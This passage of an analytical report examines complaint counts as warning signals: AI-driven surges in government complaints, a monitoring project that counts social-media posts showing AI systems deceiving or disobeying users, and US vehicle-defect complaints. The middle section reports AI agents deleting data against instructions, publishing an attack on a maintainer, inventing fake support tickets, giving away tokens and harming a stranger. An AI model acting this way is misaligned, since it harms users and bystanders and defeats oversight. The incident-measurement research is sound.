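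Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, searched for similar surges in 12 countries. They started with 2,288 government services and kept 84 cases in which demand had changed and an official or reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI. Ten of the cases involved complaints or reports to regulators. Requests had become more numerous in 60% of the 84 cases and longer or more complex in 90%, so a count of complaints would miss much of the extra work. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

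Chen cites Schmitz's research for the claim that fraud did not cause the CFPB surge. But this study does not estimate how much of any surge AI caused, and some of the increases it covers began before ChatGPT existed. The method also favours cases where officials recognised a chatbot's writing style. Officials cannot recognise that style in a short tick-box form, so AI could be increasing those submissions without anyone noticing.

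### Why cheap filing breaks comparison with earlier years

A baseline from past years is useful only if people's willingness to complain stays roughly the same, and AI can change that willingness, both among people with genuine complaints and among everyone else. Suppose an agency used to receive 20 true complaints and 20 false reports a week (these numbers are invented), and the amount of harm does not change.

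| Situation | True complaints | False reports | Total | Share that is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI writing tools | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| Harmed people become five times as likely to complain | 100 | 20 | 120 | 83% |
| False reports become five times as common | 20 | 100 | 120 | 17% |

The total triples in both later situations, but in one the agency has far better evidence than before, and in the other it has to search through 100 false reports to find the same 20 cases.

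The agency would also struggle to set a new threshold. The old one would trigger an alarm every week. If the agency adopted 120 as the new baseline, a later doubling of harm would add 100 complaints in the first situation but only 20 in the second. An increase of 20 would be easy to miss in a larger and probably more erratic total. Some statistical tests can correct for unequal reporting, but an agency still has to know whether filing became easier for everyone or only for certain kinds of complaint.

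Changes meant to stop abuse again make complaint counts harder to compare over time. On 4 February 2026 the CFPB added warnings telling people not to complain about a credit record until they had disputed it with the credit reporting agency, and required them to agree to statements about their eligibility (NCLC (2026)). By June it was also checking the email address and phone number of anyone who opened an online account. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports that the bureau proposed cutting its complaints team by 40% from its size at the start of 2025.

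These measures may deter both fraudsters and people with real grievances, so a later fall in complaints would not show that credit records had become more accurate. Complaints had not obviously fallen by November, when News 12's *Complaints rise, relief falls as CFPB cuts hit tri-state consumers* (2026) reported that they were up and that fewer consumers were getting relief.

### Who complains to consumer agencies

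Complaint rates vary widely between US states. In 2025, the CFPB received about 4,830 complaints per 100,000 people from Georgia, the highest rate of any state, and 217 from Vermont, the lowest. These rates, calculated from CFPB figures and 2020 census populations, differ 22-fold. Without credit reporting complaints, the gap narrows to about eightfold, so much of it comes from the category where organised filing is most likely.

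A community can have a high complaint rate even when most of the people harmed there do not report. In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2020), the economist Devesh Raval compared complaints with the locations of known victims from consumer protection cases, which gave him a victim count that agencies normally lack. He found that heavily Black and Hispanic communities made fewer complaints per victim than mostly white communities did.

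Such a difference can mislead an agency that ranks problems by the number of complaints. If 1,000 victims in one town send 50 complaints and 400 victims in another send 40, the towns look similar even though the first has two and a half times as many victims. The same could happen with AI systems if, for example, programmers complain readily about lost work while people who use a chatbot in their second language do not know where to complain.

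AI tools might reduce this inequality, since they can explain a form, translate it and clarify a muddled account. Schmitz and colleagues warn that fees, identity checks and in-person appointments tend to deter poorer people and those less comfortable with technology. An agency that adds such hurdles to keep out fraudulent complaints may lose complaints from the people it already hears from least. It could instead limit how many complaints one verified person can file, though verification is itself a hurdle for some.

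### Reading complaints for early warning

Erie Meyer, a former CFPB chief technologist who helped design its complaint system, argues that agencies should treat complaints as early warnings. In *Complaints.gov* (2025), a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Meyer counts at least 176 US federal and state agencies that take consumer complaints. Only the CFPB had a public database of individual complaints. Meyer proposes a shared system that would send each complaint to the right agency and let agencies search for patterns across all complaints.

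Meyer's best example involves AI. By 2023 the ten largest US banks were using chatbots for customer service, but no US complaint form had a question specifically about AI. Meyer searched the CFPB's published accounts for the word "human" and found complaints from people who could not get past automated systems. In an August 2025 complaint, one person described 19 attempts over two days to reach someone who could help. A count by category would have split these complaints among credit cards, bank accounts and loans.

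The example shows that free text can reveal a problem nobody thought to put on the form. But somebody had to think of searching for "human", so the bureau might not have found the problem without already suspecting it. Meyer also helped build the system she recommends. Even so, a search like hers could find complaints in the FTC's files about false promises of human help, whatever category the agency had put them in.

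That kind of search will soon be harder for outsiders. In August 2026 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing consumers' written accounts of their problems, citing concern that they were one-sided (Berry 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). A complaint does give only one side and is not proof. But without the written accounts, a researcher who sees complaints about a bank double can't check whether customers are describing the same new fault or someone has filed the same template many times.

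## Counting user posts about AI systems that deceive or disobey

Any researcher can read the complaints that people post on social media. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with money from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The Observatory searches X for posts in which users show an AI system deceiving them, ignoring their instructions or getting around a restriction. The number of posts it counted nearly doubled between June and July 2026. AI systems may have been behaving worse, or more people may have been using them for risky work or posting about what went wrong.

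Much of the earlier evidence of such behaviour came from laboratory tests. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* points out that in one famous test, in which a model resorted to blackmail, the researchers had repeatedly tried to make it do so. That objection doesn't apply to posts about ordinary use, which can also appear within minutes. When Replit's coding agent wiped a customer's database in 2025, the news broke on X and Replit changed the agent.

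### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the Observatory counted incidents from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. It defines scheming as covertly pursuing goals that the user or developer does not share. The count also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, which needs to meet only one half of that definition, so an incident need not involve deception. For example, an AI system that openly deletes files the user wanted to keep would count.

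| Stage | Number left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts found by keyword search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts kept by a first screen | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts scored 5 or more out of 9 | 895 | 0.5% |
| Distinct incidents after removing duplicates | 698 | 78% |

The search selected posts that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, then removed jokes, marketing and general discussion. Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, read the text and screenshots of each remaining post and scored it from 0 to 9.

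The score mainly measures the strength of the evidence. A post gets a 5 if a transcript or screenshot clearly shows behaviour that looks disobedient or covert, and an ordinary mistake is a less plausible explanation. It scores no higher because the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the post's credibility is in some doubt. Higher scores need better evidence and, towards the top of the scale, more serious behaviour. Claude was instructed to choose the lower score when unsure and to ignore how alarmed the user sounded.

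| Score | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 516 | 74% |
| 6 | 152 | 22% |
| 7 | 29 | 4% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 9 | 0 | 0% |

About three quarters of the incidents only just qualified. A cutoff of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a cutoff of 7 would have left 30.

Claude rated harm separately, from none to catastrophic. On the main scale, a post about losing years of work, supported only by an unclear screenshot, could score lower than a post with a perfect record of a trivial lie. The main scale would therefore be a poor way to decide which posts are severe enough to escalate.

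Claude also had instructions to reject posts from users who seemed paranoid or were role-playing with an AI about its sentience. That rule makes sense in a search for scheming, but it could have excluded anything Allan Brooks posted while he still believed what ChatGPT told him.

### Checking the scores

To choose a scoring model, the researchers had two experts score 52 posts and then had nine models score the same posts three times each. They measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

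κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The statistic squares each difference, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The two experts reached 0.70 with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 with the experts' consensus score, the highest of the nine models.

These figures do not show that Claude judges posts better than an expert. The consensus was usually the average of the two experts' scores, which is less noisy than either score alone. A third careful reader would therefore probably also agree with the consensus more closely than the experts agreed with each other. The researchers also chose Claude because it did best on these 52 posts, which may have slightly inflated its result.

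A more serious problem is that the researchers picked the 52 posts to include an example of each behaviour, along with some irrelevant posts, instead of sampling at random. In the real data, only about 1 in 200 of the posts that passed the first screen scored 5 or more. If Claude wrongly gave a 5 to 1 in 500 of the irrelevant posts, roughly 370 of the 895 would be mistakes, and 52 posts are too few to detect an error rate that low. Experts could estimate how many of the 895 are mistakes by reading a random sample of them.

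Even a correctly scored post may be misleading, because users can doctor a screenshot or leave out the prompt that provoked the behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues prefer links to shared conversations, which users cannot edit, but coding agents often work outside chat windows, so their users have to post screenshots. The researchers compare their data to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report their own reactions to medicines. Those reports are useful together even though nobody can vouch for every one.

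An honest user may also misread what happened. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) examines 30 episodes that users reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. In one, a user had written rules for a coding agent, but the rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with a particular tool. The agent edited files another way and never received the rules. To the user, this looks the same as an agent reading the rules and breaking them.

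### Removing duplicates

One shocking story can produce dozens of posts. In the most widely shared case, an AI agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user kept telling it to stop. That event accounted for 112 of the 895 posts, or an eighth of the uncorrected count.

The researchers removed duplicates in three steps. Software first grouped posts that described an event in similar words, which reduced 895 posts to 809 groups. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action, such as Claude deleting data, if the posts were within 60 days of each other and shared some wording. That left 690 groups. Finally, the researchers reviewed every group of three or more posts. They call this review manual, but they list Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for it.

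The last step was necessary because merging posts can hide separate harms. The software had combined six posts about Claude deleting data, but the review found that each user had lost something different, so the researchers split the group into six incidents. They also split a group of five posts about Replit, even though they describe one as a later report of a database deletion already in the group, another as a follow-up to an earlier post, and a third as a round-up of mistakes by several agents. The error is tiny next to a total of 698, but it suggests that the smaller groups, which nobody reviewed, contain more errors.

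Anyone who counts complaints has to distinguish repeated reports of one incident from separate incidents with the same cause. Two posts about the same deleted database describe one incident, but if two users each lose a database to the same fault, there are two incidents. The second user's complaint is valuable because it suggests that the fault is widespread. A helpdesk that closes the second ticket as a duplicate of a known fault loses that evidence.

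Databases built from news stories can undercount incidents. When the Observatory announced its July figures, which covered more than 300 reported incidents, the OECD's automated monitor logged the announcement as a single incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

### What the users reported

The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used free software package. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not appear to call for such an attack.

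In another case, xAI's chatbot Grok spent months telling a user about nonexistent review queues, ticket numbers and human teams that were supposedly handling the user's suggested edits to an online encyclopedia. ChatGPT had made similar false promises to Brooks, so the problem affects more than one company's chatbot.

Most of the harm was limited or easy to undo, but Claude Code deleted a live system holding two and a half years of students' work, and another agent, in charge of a cryptocurrency fund, gave a stranger about $270,000 worth of tokens. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that poor understanding of instructions could explain the most damaging cases just as well as scheming could. Developers need to know which explanation is right, because a model that misunderstands its instructions needs a different fix from one that ignores them.

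The Observatory also misses any deception that users do not notice. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, partly avoids this problem because it draws on METR's own tests and on developers' reports. It lists 44 cases, 25 of which involve both deception and going beyond the task. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. METR cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies failed to catch or did not report.

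### A fivefold rise in five months

The researchers compared the first 32 days of their data with the last 32.

| | 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 9 February to 12 March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first screen | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

Chance cannot plausibly explain a rise from 2 incidents a day to 10, and a general increase in complaints about AI would explain only part of it. If incidents had grown only as fast as the posts that passed the first screen, there would have been about 111 in the last period instead of 319. In a statistical model of the daily counts, incidents grew by about 47% a month, or roughly 27% after adjusting for the volume of both kinds of post.

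However, neither kind of post measures how many people give AI agents access to their files and accounts. People who only chat with an AI don't risk it deleting their database. OpenClaw, a popular free system for running such agents, came out in November 2025, and several new coding models followed over the winter. If many existing users moved from chatting to running agents, incidents could multiply while general complaints about AI barely changed.

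The people posting may have changed too. Programmers who run agents know how to capture a log, and a post needs a transcript or screenshot to score well, so the count could rise because users documented the same kinds of event better. The blog post and the deleted emails also both made news in the last 32 days, and readers may have responded by posting their own stories. This would be stimulated reporting, and removing duplicates does not correct for it because each new story is a separate incident.

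Modest changes of this kind could explain the whole rise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the use of agents tripled and that users who saw an agent misbehave became 1.6 times as likely to post good evidence of it. The number of counted incidents would then be 4.8 times as high, even if the agents behaved as before. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use or changes in reporting could explain their result, and say that their method cannot reliably track changes in models' tendency to scheme.

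### The record in summer 2026

The Observatory counted 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). In the 30 days to 7 August it counted 338, or 11.3 a day, above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported that researchers warned of growing risks.

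June looks unusually low in this series, with 158 incidents, or about 5.3 a day. That is half the March peak, so the July increase was mostly a return to the earlier level. The number of people using agents presumably did not halve between March and June, so either the systems behaved better for a while or users posted less about them. If changes in posting habits alone can halve the count in three months, they might also double it in one month.

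Publicity could have contributed to the rise in July. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology on 6 August, describes several incidents that had become public over the previous few weeks, in which advanced models broke through their limits and acted against real systems without authorisation. A programmer who had read about them might have been more likely to post about an agent that ignored an instruction. New models or new users could also have caused the rise. Comparing July with March also assumes that the Observatory used the same search terms and scoring model throughout.

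The Observatory also found that a growing share of incidents involved more serious deception or disobedience, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). This share matters more than the total number of incidents, because an increase in use alone would not obviously change it. But if the finding is based on the 0 to 9 scale, clearer screenshots could also have raised the scores.

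Software developers posted most of the year's cases. Eastern Eye describes one from outside that group, in which an Australian gym member's agent removed another person from the waiting list for a popular class to give its user the place. The agent apologised but could not put the other person back. That person had no obvious reason to suspect an AI, so the case became public only because somebody else noticed it.

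Other counts from the same months differ widely because they measure different things. The AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news articles, added 148 incidents of every kind from May to July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The Observatory found 464 incidents in June and July, all involving AI systems acting against people's wishes. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to an Axios report quoted in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). This much larger number suggests that few such episodes become public, but it cannot be the denominator for a rate of misbehaviour, because it counts misbehaviour rather than total use.

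### Separating harm from use and attention

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) propose a way to read such series. One of them, Simon Mylius, also worked on the Observatory's paper. Their framework separates the three factors in the formula for expected complaints: the reporting rate, the amount of use and the harm per use. An analyst using it starts with a precise question, estimates total harm and total use in two periods, and compares how fast each has grown.

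| | Use is rising | Use is falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use is rising | Escalating: act urgently | Concentrating: protect the people still affected |
| Harm per use is falling | Mitigating: keep watching closely | Receding: continue the current approach |

The framework ranks direct measurement as the best evidence, followed by estimates pieced together from partial sources, then experts' guesses. If the experts cannot agree, or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should call the trend unclassifiable. Mengesha and colleagues treat that as a finding, because it shows which data are missing.

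Their main example concerns US users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimate that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, about 1.7 times as many. Over the same period, all conversations on the subject tripled from about 4 million to 12 million. The share in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm therefore fell from 60% to 33%, and the example counts as mitigating even though the number of these conversations rose by 1.6 million.

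That conclusion depends heavily on OpenAI's figures. The researchers applied its October 2025 estimate of suicidal planning among weekly users to every chatbot in both years. They then multiplied the resulting number of conversations by a failure rate based on OpenAI's tests of its models. The fall in harm per use therefore reflects the improvement OpenAI reported. A simulation that allowed for uncertainty in the researchers' estimates gave a 59% chance that the trend was mitigating, 10% that it was escalating and 32% that it was unclassifiable.

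The same example shows how badly a raw count can mislead. An automated search of the AI Incident Database counted 2 people or conversations harmed in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that summarised broad problems, one of which was OpenAI's own statement about its users. In the OECD's monitor, matching entries rose from 8 to 77, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories from the 77, only three individual cases were left.

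Applied to the Observatory's series, the framework would start with a question such as: among sessions in which an AI agent can change a user's files, in how many each month does the agent break an instruction or conceal what it did? The Observatory's count gives a rough minimum for the harm, less any false reports. There is no public total of such sessions. The change in harm per use would be:

growth in incidents ÷ (growth in use × growth in the reporting rate)

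The table applies this to the 4.9-fold rise, with invented figures for the two unknowns.

| Growth in agent use | Growth in the reporting rate | Change in harm per use | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | None | 3.3 times | Escalating |
| 3 times | None | 1.6 times | Escalating |
| 3 times | 1.6 times | No clear change | Unclassifiable |
| 5 times | 2 times | Half | Mitigating |

Each row is consistent with what the Observatory found, so the series as a whole cannot be classified. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a steady bias cancels out when an analyst compares two periods, but that helps little here because the swings between March and August suggest that people's readiness to post may not be steady.

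The Observatory wants companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents, and governments to have emergency powers to restrict AI services temporarily. Disclosure would help most by supplying missing numbers, such as how many sessions each developer hosts. An earlier proposal, *We should start looking for scheming in the wild*, suggested privacy-preserving monitoring of ordinary use for scheming, both inside AI companies and among their customers. A company could check a random sample of sessions each month, much as OpenAI sampled conversations to estimate how many users were in distress.

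The Observatory could improve the series without the companies' help by counting every post that shows an AI agent at work, including boasts and praise, and tracking what share of them report deception or disobedience. A rise in that share would be hard to explain by growth in use or a general habit of posting screenshots, but it could still come from a trend of sharing failures in particular.

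## Owner complaints about automated driving and the US recall process

Cars are much easier to count than AI agent sessions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, knows roughly how many vehicles of each model a company has built, so it can calculate a complaint rate. Many complaints are now about software that steers and brakes, and a recall may involve only a software update.

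### From a complaint to a recall

Anyone can send NHTSA a complaint online or by phone. The agency received 75,267 in 2019, according to its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). Staff who specialise in each manufacturer read its complaints daily. They set aside complaints unrelated to safety, such as those about upholstery, and complaints unrelated to the vehicle, such as those about the road surface. About 32,500 of the 2019 complaints needed a closer look.

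When several complaints seem to describe the same fault, an investigator groups them, looks for related crashes in insurance records, news reports and government databases, and scores the risk. Managers discuss the most pressing cases at a weekly "Hot Issues" meeting, and the head of the defects office decides whether to open a formal investigation.

An investigation usually begins with a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA asks the manufacturer for its records of complaints, crashes and warranty claims. The agency aims to finish this within 120 days. If it needs more evidence, it upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, which can include vehicle tests and owner surveys and which it aims to finish within a year. If NHTSA then finds a safety defect and the manufacturer refuses to act, the agency can request a recall, order one and defend the order in court.

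Manufacturers usually recall vehicles before NHTSA opens an investigation. The law gives them five working days to report a safety defect once they know, or should know, about it. In 2019, NHTSA opened only 37 investigations but processed 966 recalls. It credits some of the early recalls to its regular meetings with manufacturers.

No fixed number of complaints triggers an investigation. NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, a booklet for owners, answers the question directly: "There is no established number." Staff weigh the number of complaints and the severity of the outcomes against how many vehicles the company made and how long they have been on the road. To combine severity with frequency, investigators use a grid like this one:

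| Would a driver notice the fault? | Likely result | Frequency 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably not | Severe injury or death | Yellow | Red | Red | Red | Red |
| Probably not | Moderate injury | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| Probably | Severe injury or death | Green | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Probably | Moderate injury | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Red |
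| Not considered | Minor injury | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

Frequency here means the rate of incidents over a set period. NHTSA defines the five levels separately for different hazards, such as loss of steering, and its published example gives no cutoffs, so outsiders can't use the grid to predict when complaints about a particular car will lead to an investigation.

On the grid, a hidden fault that could kill someone scores yellow even at the lowest frequency, while a fault that causes only minor injuries never scores higher than yellow, however common it is. Faults that give drivers no warning are treated as more serious, because drivers can't protect themselves from a danger they haven't noticed. A chatbot that flatters a deluded user would also be treated as more serious for this reason, since the user gets no warning of the danger.

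### Phantom braking in Teslas

On 16 February 2022 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. Drivers reported that the cars braked suddenly on the highway for no apparent reason while the driver assistance software was on, a problem they called phantom braking. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), the agency had received 354 complaints in nine months, none involving a crash or injury, and estimated that there were 416,000 such cars. The complaint rate was:

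354 ÷ 416,000 = 0.00085, or about 85 complaints per 100,000 cars in nine months

This rate is per car sold, not per hour of use. Some owners rarely turned the software on, and some of the cars were only a few weeks old.

NHTSA (2022) reported 758 complaints when it wrote to Tesla for information on 4 May 2022. The total was 1,182 when it closed the case on 29 June 2026 (NHTSA, *Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026).

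| Date | Complaints so far | Average per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 99 | |
| 16 February 2022 | 314 | 4.6 |
| 4 May 2022 | 758 | 5.8 |
| 29 June 2026 | 1,182 | 0.3 |

The table uses the closing document's count of 314 complaints when the investigation opened. NHTSA, which reads every complaint, had originally counted 354. The agency seems to have removed some on review, since at least four complaints on the original list are missing from the final one.

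NHTSA noted that complaints had coincided with public events, including an earlier Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage. This looks like stimulated reporting, but there was probably a real change in the cars as well. Tesla had switched from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, and some of its complaint and field data were consistent with that change. Tesla also released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the braking. Complaints later fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. They may have fallen because the updates worked, media coverage declined or owners got used to the problem.

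NHTSA closed the case without requiring Tesla to do anything. The cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds, and drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. The agency found no collisions and described a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but it did not conclude that the cars had no defect. Drivers behind a braking Tesla might also have been frightened, but they would have had little reason to report a fault in someone else's car.

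By then the complaint rate was 170 per 100,000 cars in a fleet of 695,000, twice the rate when the case opened, but the increase did not outweigh the absence of crashes.

The investigation also revealed that Tesla had received 25,731 complaints, about 22 for every one sent to NHTSA. The closing document separately lists 3,547 distinct vehicles, but it is unclear which complaints they relate to. If they relate to Tesla's complaints, all of those complaints came from 0.5% of the fleet, with an average of about seven per car. Counting each complaint as a different car would raise that share to 3.7%.

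### Toyota's surge and its real defects

The best-known surge in complaints about cars came after Toyota's recalls became national news in 2009 and early 2010, when many owners reported unintended acceleration. Some Toyotas did have dangerous faults, so the reports may not have been only a product of the publicity.

*Identifying and Investigating Vehicle Safety Defects* (Scovel, 2014), testimony to the US Senate by the Transportation Department's inspector general, described two defects in Toyota cars. Floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal, and some pedals could stick when partly pressed. In autumn 2009 Toyota claimed to have dealt with the root cause by recalling eight models over the mats, but it had left out other cars just as prone to the problem. Weeks earlier, it had taken steps to hide the sticking pedals from NHTSA. The company later admitted misleading the public and the regulator,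 and forfeited $1.2 billion.

Scovel's testimony contains no monthly complaint counts, so it can't show how much of the surge came from publicity. The phantom braking figures are better for following a surge over time, but they can't isolate the effect of publicity either. The Toyota case does show that investigators need to examine cars even when they are confident that news coverage has increased the number of complaints.

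### Tesla cars that ran red lights

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla software that steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver supervises. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents in which cars went through red lights, entered lanes of oncoming traffic or broke other traffic laws. Owners had reported 44 of them, and the other 14 came from crash reports that companies must file and from the media.

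The investigation covered about 2.9 million vehicles, so owners had filed 1.5 complaints per 100,000 vehicles. That is about a fiftieth of the rate of phantom braking complaints when NHTSA opened that case. But the 58 incidents included 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Several incidents had happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the fault was repeatable. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem at that intersection.

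NHTSA sent Tesla detailed questions on 3 December, in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). All Global News' *Tesla FSD Red Light & Lane Crossing Complaints Surge* reports that the agency had by then counted 80 incidents, 62 of them reported by owners. News coverage of the investigation's opening may have prompted some of the 18 additional complaints, an effect known as stimulated reporting.

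In January 2026, NHTSA extended Tesla's deadline for answering some of the questions to 23 February. One reason Tesla gave for needing more time was that searching its files for words that might describe a traffic violation returned a large amount of unrelated material (NHTSA, 2026).

Another investigation of FSD began without any owner complaints. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, all reported under the mandatory system. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, with one death on record. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists no complaints. The case still went further through the process than the phantom braking case, which had 1,182 complaints.

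However, a crash doesn't guarantee further action. In April 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Actually Smart Summon, which lets owners call their parked car to them. The agency had found about 100 minor crashes but no injuries, and Tesla had improved the feature through software updates, according to S&P Global's *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon feature after software updates*. The case file lists 17 owner complaints.

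### Waymo taxis and school buses

In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed one of Waymo's driverless taxis driving around a stopped school bus, according to Michigan Public (2025). US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing the road. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October, citing that single media report.

The school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, soon provided more evidence. It wrote that it had documented 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars. Five happened after Waymo assured the district in a 5 November letter that software updates were in place (Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). By early December the district had counted 20 passes, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*.

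Waymo announced a recall on 5 December. It said it believed its recent fixes had made the cars safer, and it refused the Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). The formal notice on 10 December covered 3,067 vehicles and came 54 days after NHTSA opened its investigation.

The violations continued after the recall, and by late January 2026 the Austin district had documented 23 in total, according to Education Week (2026). On 23 January the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety improvements, opened its own inquiry. Its investigators are examining an incident on 12 January and the earlier ones in Austin.

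The bus cameras were better than complaints for checking whether the fix had worked, because they recorded passing cars regardless of publicity about the recall. A passenger who had read about the recall might be more likely to report a violation, or might assume that Waymo had already dealt with it. The district's count leaves out how often Waymo cars met a stopped bus and behaved correctly, so it can't give a violation rate, but the violations after the recall were enough to show that the problem remained.

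| Investigation | Reports at the opening | Harm in those reports | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla phantom braking | 354 owner complaints | No crashes | Closed after more than four years, with no action required |
| Tesla FSD in poor visibility | 4 mandatory crash reports | 4 crashes, one of them fatal | Engineering analysis after 17 months |
| Tesla FSD traffic violations | 44 owner complaints, 14 crash or media reports | 14 crashes, 23 people injured | More questions to Tesla, with some answers due in February 2026 |
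| Waymo and school buses | 1 media report | A car passed a stopped school bus | Recall after 54 days |

Severity doesn't explain every difference in the table. Waymo had 19 violations among 3,067 vehicles, or about one for every 160, compared with one phantom braking complaint for every 1,200 Teslas. Waymo also owns its taxis and runs them for much of the day, and the school district had video of each violation. But NHTSA had only one report when it opened the Waymo case, which it would not have done under a rule requiring hundreds of complaints.

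### Complaints compared with mandatory crash reports

NHTSA's standing general order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving systems. NHTSA continued the requirement in an amended version in 2025, according to Foley & Lardner, a law firm. The October 2025 investigation of traffic violations shows what these reports add to complaints:

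| Source | Incidents | Crashes | People injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner complaints | 44 | 3 | 5 |
| Mandatory crash reports and media | 14 | 11 | 18 |

Owner complaints were NHTSA's only source for 41 of the 44 incidents in which nobody crashed, but they covered only 3 of the 14 crashes. A car that runs a red light at an empty intersection may do the same at a busy one, so owners who report such incidents can warn of a fault before it injures anyone.

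Crash reports don't depend on the driver's willingness to complain. A driver may be badly hurt, may blame themselves, or may not know whether the software was on during the crash. People outside the car know even less about what was controlling it. The company may have records that show whether the software was on.

But a crash-reporting rule would not have revealed phantom braking, which caused no known crashes, or a Waymo taxi that drove past a school bus without hitting anyone. It also depends on the company learning of a crash and reporting it promptly. In January 2026 Tesla was answering the questions about traffic violations and also an audit query, which NHTSA uses to check whether a manufacturer has met its reporting duties. The query does not establish that Tesla broke the rules. Toyota's concealment of the sticking pedals shows more clearly why a regulator needs some evidence that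 doesn't come from the manufacturer.

### What auditors found

Government auditors have criticised NHTSA's handling of complaints for years. Scovel reported that in 2011 the agency's database did not record whether staff had reviewed a complaint on time or used it in an investigation, so NHTSA could not show how often complaints had led to action. The agency changed the database the following year.

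A further audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), found that many complaint screeners did not consistently use the data available to them, according to National Law Review. The staff who interpreted statistical tests of manufacturers' reports had no training in statistics. According to Automotive Fleet, the defects office had only eight complaint screeners and 16 investigators, and did not verify that manufacturers' injury and death reports were complete.

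NHTSA then reorganised the office and increased its staff from 54 in 2016 to 88 in 2021, but the number of investigations barely changed. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) found that 26 of 27 investigations in a random sample from 2018 and 2019 missed their deadlines, as did 7 of 8 in a selection from 2021.

| Stage | Target | Average time open, 2018–2019 sample | Average time open, 2021 sample |
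|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | 120 days | 617 days | 296 days |
| Engineering analysis | 365 days | 1,001 days | 307 days (one case) |

The later figures look better, but half of the 2021 investigations were still open when the auditors measured them. The phantom braking investigation, which was in neither sample, took 1,594 days, about 13 times the target for a preliminary evaluation. NHTSA staff blamed the delays on limited resources, a large increase in correspondence and the time manufacturers took to answer questions. Managers also argued that thorough work takes longer.

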